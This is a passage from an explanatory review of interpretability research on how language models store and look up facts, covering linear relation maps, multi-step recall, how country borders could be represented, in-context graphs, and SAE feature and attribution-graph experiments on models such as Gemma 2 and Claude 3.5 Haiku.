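In the trained models, a separate linear map for each relation could read the answer from a subject's vector almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. When Ravfogel and colleagues used these maps to replace one answer in a vector, the model's response for that relation changed to match, and its responses for the other relations mostly stayed the same.

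In the most direct test of where the facts are, the researchers invented a new set of random facts and froze the whole model except for the subject vectors. Without further training, they calculated for each subject the shortest vector from which the existing maps would produce all the new answers. The paper describes the MLP's accuracy on the new facts as "substantial", whereas it should have been at chance if the MLP had stored the old facts. This MLP had learned a general way to select an answer. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a model trained with frozen vectors, accuracy was close to chance, because that MLP had learned particular facts.

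Models too small to hold all the facts tended to answer a different question about the same subject, such as naming Australia's largest city, Sydney, when asked for its capital. A model with 48 dimensions and 16 relations got 59% of its answers right, and 84% of its errors were of this kind. If errors were random, the share would be 0.37%. In a frozen-vector model with similar accuracy, it was 39%. The share of such errors could therefore help researchers tell the two forms of memory apart in real models, although Ravfogel and colleagues have not yet tried this.

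### Questions that chain several facts

Questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" are harder, because the answer to one lookup is the subject of the next. A model that answers in one pass could store the answers for all such chains of relations in the subject's vector, but with ten relations there are 100 chains of two steps and 10,000 of four. It could instead look up one fact per layer, using an MLP with a neuron for every pair of subject and relation.

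The model can avoid this problem by writing out the intermediate answers, which is known as chain of thought. Once it has written the wife's name, that name is a new token whose vector already contains her mother's identity. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for a million subjects and ten relations. These constructions encode each answer as a 20-digit binary code, so their vectors are shorter than those in Theorem 4.1.

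| Steps in the question | Vector length, one pass | Vector length, writing out each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 228 |
| 2 | 2,007 | 230 |
| 3 | 20,008 | 232 |
| 4 | 200,009 | 234 |

An activation with 4,096 numbers would have room for two steps but not three. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that either the vectors or the other weights must be large if a model is to answer every chain correctly without chain of thought. The proof allows for any set of facts, even random ones. Real facts have patterns that a model could use, so the numbers in the table are not limits for real models.

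In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on questions of up to four steps. Without the written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations increased. But all these models had one layer, while the one-pass constructions in the theory use a layer for each step, so some of the failures may come from too little depth rather than from vectors that are too short.

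### What probes find in real models

In the artificial models, every subject is a single token with its own trainable vector. Real models have no such vector for a name like "Joe Montana", which spans several tokens, so some part of the network has to build one. Evidence from GPT-2 XL suggests that the early MLPs do this. The facts about Montana would then be in the weights of those MLPs. The MLPs could well work as an associative memory that maps names to bundles of attributes, even if later layers select from the bundle in the way Ravfogel and colleagues describe. Geometric memory therefore explains how a real model looks up a fact better than it explains where the model stores one.

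Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether real models have such bundles, using facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text to database entries. They kept only facts where the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's activations to the stored vector for that token, then ranked the whole vocabulary by how well each token's vector matched the map's output.

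In Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, the maps ranked the right token first for 53 to 55% of subjects (the Hits@1 score). Always giving a relation's most common answer would have scored 14 to 18%. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through each model, which fits the idea that the model gradually adds information about the subject. The score was about 85% for the languages a person speaks and about 60% for countries.

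These results are much weaker evidence than the experiments on artificial models. The maps missed nearly half of the facts, even though the test included only facts that the models appeared to have stored. The missing answers may be in the activations in a form that no linear map can read, or the models may add them later from the weights of their attention heads. Ravfogel and colleagues also did not change the activations of the real models, so they did not test whether later layers use the answers the maps found.

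## How could a model represent which countries border which?

In the experiments on capitals, each country had one correct answer, and the question ran only from country to city. Bordering runs both ways, so if Spain borders Portugal, Portugal borders Spain, and a country usually has several neighbours. *KoRC* (2023), a reading-comprehension benchmark, counts two countries as sharing a border if they meet by land or water, even at a single point. The answers in its example are Argentina's five neighbours (Paraguay, Chile, Uruguay, Bolivia and Brazil), while Iceland has no land neighbours. A model can represent such a relation with a matrix, but not by adding a fixed vector to a country's representation.

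### Why adding a fixed vector fails

Suppose a model went from a country to its neighbour by adding a vector r, as word vectors go from France to Paris. Let a be the vector for Spain and b the vector for Portugal. Since each borders the other,

b = a + r and a = b + r.

Putting the first equation into the second gives a = a + 2r, so r = 0 and a = b, which means Spain and Portugal would have the same vector. The same argument applies to Spain and France, then to France and Germany, and so on across every land border, so the countries from Portugal to China would all have the same vector.

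An approximate version fails too. The step from Spain to Portugal is the opposite of the step from Portugal to Spain, so the average step over all borders, counted in both directions, is zero regardless of where the countries' vectors lie. *LineaRE* (2020), a paper on systems that learn vectors from lists of facts, points out that every symmetric relation gets the same zero vector. Such a system therefore could not distinguish "borders" from "is married to".

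The method would fail even if bordering ran only one way, because a country can border several others. If Spain + r has to equal both Portugal and France, then Portugal and France must have the same vector.

Multiplication can represent the fact that borders run both ways, but not that a country can have several neighbours. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) represents a relation by multiplying each number in a country's vector by a fixed factor. For a symmetric relation, every factor is 1 or −1. For example, the factors (1, −1) take Spain at (2, 3) to Portugal at (2, −3), and applying them again leads back to Spain. But multiplication gives only one result for each country, so it can't also take Spain to France.

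### A matrix that returns all the neighbours

A matrix can return several neighbours at once by adding up their vectors. Take the chain Portugal, Spain, France, Germany and ignore all other countries. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two countries share a border and a 0 elsewhere:

| | Portugal | Spain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
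| France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let the countries have perpendicular vectors, so that Portugal is (1, 0, 0, 0), Spain is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Then

A·Spain = (1, 0, 1, 0) = Portugal + France.

Projecting this result onto each country's vector gives 1 for Portugal and France and 0 for Spain and Germany. The matrix is symmetric, so it represents each border in both directions.

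Multiplying by A again takes a second step. Portugal leads back to Spain, and France leads to both Spain and Germany:

A·(Portugal + France) = (0, 2, 0, 1) = 2·Spain + Germany.

Each number counts the routes from Spain to a given country that cross two borders. Two routes return to Spain, one through Portugal and one through France, and only one reaches Germany. A model that used this result to find the countries two borders away would have to discard Spain, which has the highest score.

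This is an associative memory, so it can't work out the neighbours of a country it was not built to include. A language model also writes one token at a time. If Portugal and France have equal scores, the model has to name one and then lower that country's score before it can name the other.

Experiments with fitted matrices seem to show that relations with several answers are hard to represent. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) fitted linear maps to the vectors of related words from three models and measured the error, which is zero for a perfect fit. The error was between 1.11 and 1.30 for parts and wholes, where each word can have several partners. It was about 0.33 for binary opposites, where fewer words have several partners. Opposites had the lower error even though the relation is symmetric, so the number of answers seems to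 matter more than symmetry.

But part of this error probably arises because the fit treats each pair separately. The matrix is fitted to map Spain's vector to exactly Portugal's and also to exactly France's. The best compromise under squared error is the midpoint of the two, which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each if they are perpendicular and have length 1. The midpoint is still closer to Portugal and France than to any other country, so the matrix can give the right list of neighbours despite the error.

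A bilinear form avoids the problem by scoring pairs instead of producing an answer:

score(a, b) = aᵀ·M·b.

If M is the adjacency matrix, the score is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) tested for this form in models trained on facts about invented families. Some of these models had the reversal curse, meaning they learned a fact in one direction but could not use it in the other. In the models without it, a bilinear probe became much more precise in layers 6 to 9. The probe was fitted on 125 families and tested on 125 others, so it had not just memorised the pairs. A model could plausibly represent borders in a bilinear form too, but the experiment did not test borders.

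### Close on the map is not the same as bordering

Even a model with a good map could not work out which countries share a border from the distances between them. Finland and Estonia have no land border although their capitals are about 80 km apart, while Russia and North Korea share one with capitals about 6,400 km apart. Any cut-off long enough to count Russia and North Korea as neighbours would also count Finland and Estonia, along with thousands of other pairs. Measuring between the nearest points of two countries instead of their capitals would not fix this, because Tajikistan and Pakistan do not share a border but are separated by a strip of Afghanistan less than 20 km wide at its narrowest point. A coordinate probe that finds one latitude and one longitude per country therefore does not show whether the model represents borders.

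OpenAI's GPT-3 sometimes named nearby countries when asked for bordering ones. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) gives three examples. For Barbados, which has no neighbours according to the answer key, GPT-3 named Trinidad and Tobago. For Cuba, it named the United States, which was correct, but also the Bahamas, Haiti, Jamaica, and the Turks and Caicos Islands. For Bahrain, it named Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while the key listed Iran and Saudi Arabia.

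These answers fit a model that relies on closeness, but the answer key is unreliable. It lists Iran as a neighbour of Bahrain, although only sea lies between them. By the same rule, Qatar should be listed too, because the International Court of Justice drew a sea boundary between Qatar and Bahrain in 2001. Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago should also count as neighbours, since they have had a sea boundary since 2006. Researchers need to decide whether sea boundaries count before they can treat such answers as mistakes.

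Wording also affects the answers. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) tested an older model by having it fill in a missing word in sentences about which states share a border. It scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model gives. F1 was about 6% for "The neighbouring state of X is …" and about 25% for "… is a neighbouring state of X". Both sentences test the same fact, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

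### A direct test of borders

In their 2021 study of city locations, Liétard and colleagues also tested borders directly. They trained a probe, a small nonlinear neural network with 100 neurons, to predict whether two countries share a border from a language model's activations for them. On unseen pairs, its accuracy ranged from 81% for GPT-2 to 87% for the large version of BERT, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. With static Word2Vec vectors, it reached 85%.

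A probe could reach this accuracy without any information about borders. Suppose half the pairs are neighbours and the rest are random pairs from around the world. Nearly all neighbours are on the same continent, compared with only about one in five random pairs. A probe that classifies two countries as neighbours whenever they are on the same continent would be right for almost 90% of the pairs. Liétard and colleagues take the high scores of all the models as a sign that probing for local relations is not enough.

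More recent models also place countries from the same region closer together. *The Culture Within* (2026) averaged the activations for each of 75 countries in three models and subtracted what all the countries had in common. Two countries in the same region were 72 to 81% as far apart as two countries in different regions. The difference is clear, but it doesn't explain most of the variation in distance. It also doesn't show whether the models represent borders, because many pairs of countries in the same region don't share one.

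No published test seems to separate sharing a border from being close together in the activations of a current large language model. Such a test would compare pairs of countries that share a border with pairs that are equally far apart but don't, and would leave some countries out of the probe's training data entirely. The probe would also have to do better than one trained on static word vectors.

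### Graphs that models memorise in training

A model that learned borders only as pairs could still end up with vectors that reflect the wider map. Countries and their borders form a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. A geometric memory of the kind Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe breaks the graph's adjacency matrix down into one vector per node and scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors.

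The chain of four countries shows what this adds. The two strongest patterns in its adjacency matrix have eigenvalues 1.618 and 0.618. Multiplying each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, as in the map from word statistics, gives

Portugal = (0.473, 0.473), Spain = (0.765, 0.292), France = (0.765, −0.292), Germany = (0.473, −0.473).

The dot products of these vectors are:

| | Portugal | Spain | France | Germany |
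|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Spain | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Germany | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Neighbours score 0.50, countries two borders apart score 0.22, and Portugal and Germany, which are three apart, score 0. The adjacency matrix contains only direct borders, but the vectors also show how far apart countries are when they don't share one. Their one obvious fault is that Spain scores highest with itself. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, trained networks usually correct for this with an additional mechanism.

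In their main experiment, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a star-shaped graph, with many separate paths of equal length leading away from a central node. They trained transformers on two tasks: learning which nodes are linked, and naming the first node on the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With only a table of links, a model would have to trace the path back one link at a time, for up to ten links. The researchers trained the models on the second task for 75% of the paths and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 100% in some cases, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

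The models could do this because the endpoint and the first node of a path had more similar vectors than nodes on different paths, which let the models find the answer in one step. This similarity also appeared when the researchers trained models only on individual links, even though no training example had included both ends of a path.

Geometric memory is imprecise, which makes it harder to tell whether two countries touch. A model might need both kinds of memory, with a layout for general questions about location and a list of pairs for borders.

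On the large graphs, the models had to be trained on each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse, although this may not be necessary on small graphs. A language model trained on "Portugal borders Spain" may therefore not learn that Spain borders Portugal unless that also appears in its training text. The experiments also leave out much of what makes real borders difficult to represent. The star has no loops, whereas France, Germany and Switzerland all border one another. Its nodes also have no properties besides their links, unlike countries, whose vectors have to encode capitals, languages, currencies and much else.

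### Graphs that models build from a prompt

Language models can also learn a graph from a prompt, without any change to their weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They generated a sequence by moving at random between neighbouring words, and gave it to Llama 3.1 8B without describing the grid. As the sequence grew longer, the average activations for the words came to form the same grid. Rings and honeycomb patterns produced similar results.

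They measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i, j)·‖h(i) − h(j)‖²,

where h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 for neighbouring words and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would be zero if all the words had the same vector, which is the collapse that a fixed translation vector would cause for countries. That did not happen in Llama, where the words stayed apart. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model began to put much more probability on words that were allowed to come next. Simply copying earlier pairs from the prompt would have produced a different learning curve.

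A model can retain the structure it learned in training even when a prompt gives it a new graph. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions in the activations still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. With enough text, the model nevertheless predicted the next day in the scrambled order well. A prompt about an imaginary map of Europe might likewise add a second layout without removing the real one.

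*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such layouts form in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, but found that the models make little use of them for other tasks. The models continued the sequence reliably when they had to do so immediately. Accuracy fell sharply when the sequence was in the user's message and the model answered in its own turn, although the layout in the activations was just as good.

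In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "go two squares down" and had to apply it to a new word. They were right about 40% of the time on a grid of 16 words and mostly did worse on other layouts. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Even the best reasoning models of early 2026, which write out intermediate steps, were not reliable on this task. A model could therefore have a clear map of neighbours in its activations and still fail to answer questions about it.

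### Links or coordinates?

A model that reads "Portugal borders Spain. Spain borders France." could store the two links separately and combine them when a question requires it, or it could work out a position for each country as it reads. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, ran experiments that distinguish between these possibilities, mostly with relations other than borders. They tested 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of problem. The problems covered family trees, orderings such as who is older, interactions in biological networks, and equivalence.

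Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and asked about a third relationship that followed from them. For example, if Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, then Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so the models could not have relied on associations between particular names.

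To find out how the models stored the relationships, Qin and colleagues built "mosaics" by combining activations from different prompts. They took the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol and replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a second prompt, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. If the activations at "Eve" contained the fact "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. It named Alice instead, and named Carol as Eve's daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, so the model must have represented the places separately from the names.

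The model combined names and places by addition. The researchers subtracted the activation for a person in one place from the activation for the same person in another to get a vector for the change of place. Adding this vector to one person's activation in a new prompt and subtracting it from another's made the model answer as if the two had swapped places. A fixed vector works here because it only has to move a name from one place to another, rather than represent the relation "has daughter".

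The next mosaic tested whether the model records links or coordinates. In one prompt, Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The other prompt differed only in its opening, "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister. Qin and colleagues replaced the first prompt's activations for the second relationship, including those at "Carol", with the corresponding activations from the second prompt. If Carol's activation recorded a position computed from all the preceding text, the model should now call her Alice's sister. If it recorded only the link from Beth to Carol, the model should still call her Alice's granddaughter.

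The models mostly gave the answer that fits separate links. They seem to store pairs and combine them when they process the question, much as multiplying by the adjacency matrix twice leads from Spain to Germany. But some answers, mostly in family trees, shifted towards the one that coordinates would predict, and a few matched it closely. Qin and colleagues do not know why certain questions have this effect.

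They also located the parts of the activations that connect names to places. In attention, keys determine what the model finds in earlier text, and values are what it retrieves. One small set of key-value pairs, spread over many layers, led from a name to its place, and another led from a place to its name. When they changed only the second set for Alice, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. Models therefore don't need a single consistent record for both directions. An equivalent change to a border could make a model list Spain among Portugal's neighbours but leave Portugal out of Spain's.

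*Cognitive Maps* conflicts less with the grid experiments than it may seem to, because the prompts and the relations differ. A two-sentence prompt provides little basis for a layout, while a long random walk repeats the same links many times. In the grid, the only relation is adjacency, which similar vectors can express, but similarity can't show which of two people is the mother and which is the daughter. Equivalence is symmetric, like bordering, but it is also transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Bordering is not transitive, since Portugal borders Spain and Spain borders France, but Portugal does not border France.

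*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that models can also look up facts in a prompt by their order. Its prompts listed four facts of one kind, such as who owns which animal. Adding a vector for, say, "third" made a Qwen model select the third fact in 72% of cases. A vector obtained from a different relation worked almost as well, at 70%. The rates were much lower for Gemma (47% and 46%) and Llama (18% and 16%). Qin and colleagues had ruled out the order of the words as an explanation for their own results. Their facts formed a chain, while the facts here were separate, so models may use whichever method suits the text.

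None of these prompt experiments shows how a model stores in its weights a fact it learned in training, such as the border between France and Spain. Qin and colleagues point out that, for facts learned in training, earlier studies found that the model adds an entity's attributes to the entity's own activation. Their first mosaic ruled this out for facts in a prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues describe how such attributes could share one vector, but they assume exactly one answer per relation, and for borders the vector would have to hold a list of countries.

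### A feature for the word "neighbouring"

A feature that looks like it represents the border relation may mainly track a word. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues models' features, lists one in GPT-2 that responds to "neighbouring" and its American spelling. Its strongest activation, 43.5, is in a passage about "neighbouring Syria", and others are in passages about France, Cameroon and Colombia. But it also responds to the word in passages about cells in biology (about 33), a layer of the atmosphere (34) and districts of a city (38). It reaches only 6.8 for the noun "neighbours" in a sentence about diplomatic relations between two countries.

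The feature therefore responds to a word more than to a relation between countries. It can't contain the fact that a particular pair shares a border. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes "neighbouring" in "neighbouring France", it has not yet reached "France". The feature's direct effect on the next word is also the same in every text. It favours words such as "neighbors", "territories" and "regions", and no country is among the ten words it favours most.

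A second GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia is closer to international relations, and is automatically described as "references to various countries and their relationships in different contexts". It makes the words "countries", "bordering", "treaty" and "embassies" more likely, but again no country's name is among its ten strongest effects. Either feature could help the model detect that the text is about neighbours, much as a separate signal selects the capital when a model answers a question about a country. To get from Spain to Portugal and France, the model would have to combine the signal for neighbours with information about Spain. The record of which countries border which would have to be in that combination, and a list of the words that activate a single feature can't show it.

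## What happens when features for countries and relations are changed?

If a model answers by combining features for a country with features for a relation, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. For example, replacing the features for China with those for Nigeria should make the model answer a question about China's capital with Nigeria's capital. In two small open models, such changes to ten countries and three relations produced the expected answer in at least 90% of cases. Similar changes were much less effective for relations between words, such as a verb and its past tense.

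### Grouping features that are active together

A model rarely represents a country with one SAE feature. Researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, and several features in a layer may respond to the same country. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore grouped features that are active at the same points in a text. The study used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers, and existing SAEs with 16,384 features per layer.

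The relations were capital, currency and main language, and the ten countries included China, Nigeria, Spain and Japan. Each prompt gave the answers for Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then stopped before the answer for one of the ten countries, as in "The capital city of China is". The model completed all 30 prompts correctly.

In every layer, Deng and colleagues kept the five strongest features at each token. They linked a feature to one in the next layer if the correlation between their activations, measured across the tokens of the prompt, was above 0.9. Suppose a prompt had only three tokens:

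| Feature | "Peru" | "Lima" | "China" |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, layer 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| China, layer 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Any country, layer 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The researchers linked the two China features because their correlation is 1, but did not link the China feature in layer 5 to the feature for any country because their correlation is 0.5. They then dropped every feature that is active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large collection of texts, because they considered such features too general. Each set of features connected by the remaining links became a component.

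A link means that two features are active together, not that one activates the other. The residual stream carries information forward, so the SAEs at two layers may have picked up the same information as two linked features. A component that runs through 20 layers could be one persistent signal rather than a chain of 20 steps.

To find the components that matter, Deng and colleagues set all the features in a component to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

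KL divergence = Σ p·log(p/q),

where p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the change. The result is zero if nothing changes. Usually only a few components had a large effect. For the country prompts, the researchers then chose the components whose removal changed the answer in the most meaningful way. They could not rely on the features' automatic descriptions, because no component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

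The main China component was the same in the capital and currency prompts, and the language component was almost the same for China and Nigeria. The model therefore seems to reuse its China features across questions and its "language" features across countries.

### Removing the country or the relation

The table shows the model's most likely next words before and after the removal of a component.

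| Prompt | Unchanged model | Country removed | "Capital" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 10% | the 12%, China 7%, Beijing 6%, Shanghai 5% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85%, Lagos 11% | New 8%, Islamabad 7%, Kathmandu 6% | Lagos 17%, the 12%, Nigeria 7%, Abuja 3% |

Without the features for the country, the model still names a capital ("New" is probably the start of "New Delhi"). Without the features for the relation, it tends towards words connected with the country, and Nigeria's largest city becomes a more likely answer than its capital. This matches what the experiments on relation matrices suggested, that the subject supplies the candidates and a separate signal selects among them.

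Removing these features is a mild intervention, because they are inactive on at least 99% of tokens. Its effects were also fairly specific. With the components for one country and relation removed, the model still correctly answered the questions about other countries and relations, and it answered 93% of a separate set of translation questions correctly.

Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer. China's runs through nearly the whole model, while Nigeria's is concentrated in the early and middle layers. Most relation components occupy only the last quarter to half of the layers. This is compatible with the finding that the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the subject does, because a country's features can be active at the country's name from the start, long before attention moves any of that information to the last position.

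A 2025 version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only countries and reported that later features in a relation component tend to have larger effects. The 2026 version found the opposite for the features that select a language to translate into, so the pattern does not hold for all relations.

### From China's currency to Nigeria's capital

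Deng and colleagues next tried to make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt. They used a new prompt format, a plain question without examples, to check that the components did not depend on the original wording.

For one question, about the currency of China, the researchers set the features in the China and currency components to zero. They then raised each feature in the Nigeria component by 15% of its highest recorded activation, and each feature in the capital component by 45% of its own. Although the prompt mentioned neither Nigeria nor capitals, the model's most likely answer became "Abuja", with a probability of 70%, followed by "Lagos" with 25%.

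They repeated this for every combination of countries and relations. They also did the same for translating 11 English words into three languages and for five operations on eight verbs, such as forming the past tense. In the table, "concept" means the country, word or verb.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
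| Verb operations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The larger Gemma 2 9B had similar results for countries (93%, 97% and 92%). Deng and colleagues chose the strengths that worked best on these same questions, so all the rates are somewhat optimistic.

Some combinations also worked less often than the averages suggest. Changing both parts always worked when the target was a capital, but it worked in only 22% of cases for Japan's currency and 50% for Poland's. Most failures in the country task were answers of the right kind for the wrong country.

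The scoring is lenient because an answer usually counts as correct if it contains the right name, even if it also contains a wrong one. When the researchers steered from China's language to Nigeria's capital, the most likely first word was "Lagos" (73%), followed by "Abuja" (23%), and the full answer named both cities. Steering to Nigeria's capital still has a success rate of 100%. The capital component makes the model name a major city, but it does not always distinguish the capital from the largest city.

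Steering verbs towards the past tense, a synonym or an antonym never worked, which helps explain what the relation components do. Deng and colleagues suggest that the components for countries and translation raise the probability of a class of words, such as currencies or Spanish words. This resembles the offset in a linear relational embedding, which is the same for every verb and so cannot turn "break" into "broke". The country experiments used only relations for which one answer is enough, so they do not show whether a component for "borders" could produce a list of neighbouring countries.

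### Tracing which feature contributes to which

Two features can activate together without one causing the other. An attribution graph shows how much each feature contributes to each later one on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first built a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder uses features to predict what the MLPs will output. This one had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers kept the attention weights fixed at the values they had in the original model. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

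contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

Suppose the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and the "state" feature has an activation of 2. Their connections to "Texas" have weights of 0.6 and 0.5. "Texas" then receives 5 × 0.6 = 3 from "Dallas" and 2 × 0.5 = 1 from "state", so three quarters of its input comes from "Dallas".

The transcoder does not reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph includes error nodes that add back the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers deleted the features and connections that contributed little and grouped similar features by hand.

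### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Austin" with a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between the two cities, which appear together in many texts.

In the graph, features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features related to Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate another group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to features that promote "Austin".

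The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features shut off the Texas group, and the top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of New York and California. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals led to answers that were not capitals.

Suppressing Dallas interrupts both routes, so it cannot show which one matters more. The researchers therefore left the Dallas features active, suppressed the Texas features, and inserted features from similar prompts about other places, such as the California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists five such replacements and gives the strength of the inserted features as a multiple of their normal activation.

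| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The direct route from Dallas was not strong enough to keep "Austin" as the answer in any of these cases. This is good evidence that the Texas step controls the answer on this prompt. Features for places other than American states had to be activated much more strongly to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into a computation about states.

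Some of the supporting measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because Lindsey and colleagues hold features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the attribution graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important check. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter.

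*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used automatic grouping to compare graphs for Dallas and Oakland. Features in early layers often carried over from one city to the other (a transfer rate of 64%), while the late features that promote a particular answer were specialised. This is consistent with a shared procedure applied to different contents. But across the paper's examples, graphs simplified enough to read carried only 54% of the influence from input to output.

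### Two-step recall over many questions

Measuring how often a model recalls facts in two steps requires testing many prompts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 on tens of thousands of questions, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" They checked whether describing the singer strengthened the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening this signal brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when the question names him. For some kinds of question, over 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second, so the intermediate answer was often present without having much influence on the final one.

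A model may answer wrongly because it finds the intermediate answer too late, after the early and middle layers that could have looked up the next fact. Biran and colleagues tested this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. That figure is generous because it counts a question as corrected if any of the many possible pairs of layers worked, but it suggests that the model had the necessary facts and ran out of layers. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids this problem, as it does in Ravfogel and colleagues' theoretical models.

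In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by direct association. In cases where a model got both separate facts right, the best models combined them correctly about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, so geography is an unusually favourable case. The Texas step is compatible with these results, because a model can have a working two-step route for places and still lack one for most other things. All these figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

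### Features for known and unknown entities

A model also has features that affect whether it looks up a fact at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE feature, they then calculated

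separation score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it,

and reversed the subtraction to find features for known entities. A feature that responds to 70% of unknown cities and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. To find a feature that works for everything, they took each feature's lowest score over the four kinds of entity and picked the feature for which this was highest. In Gemma 2 2B, the best features were in the middle layers. One responded to San Francisco, and its counterpart responded to a city called Anthon.

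Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of the 100 questions about each kind of entity, and also refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent a date of birth for a fictional player, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

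The researchers also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because it involves no artificial push.

The "unknown" feature works partly by disrupting the attention heads that fetch an entity's attributes, so it can prevent the model from retrieving a city's country. It contains no information about which country that is. A component for Nigeria and a "known entity" feature both affect an answer about Nigeria, but only the component is specific to that country.

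### Do SAE features match the model's own units?

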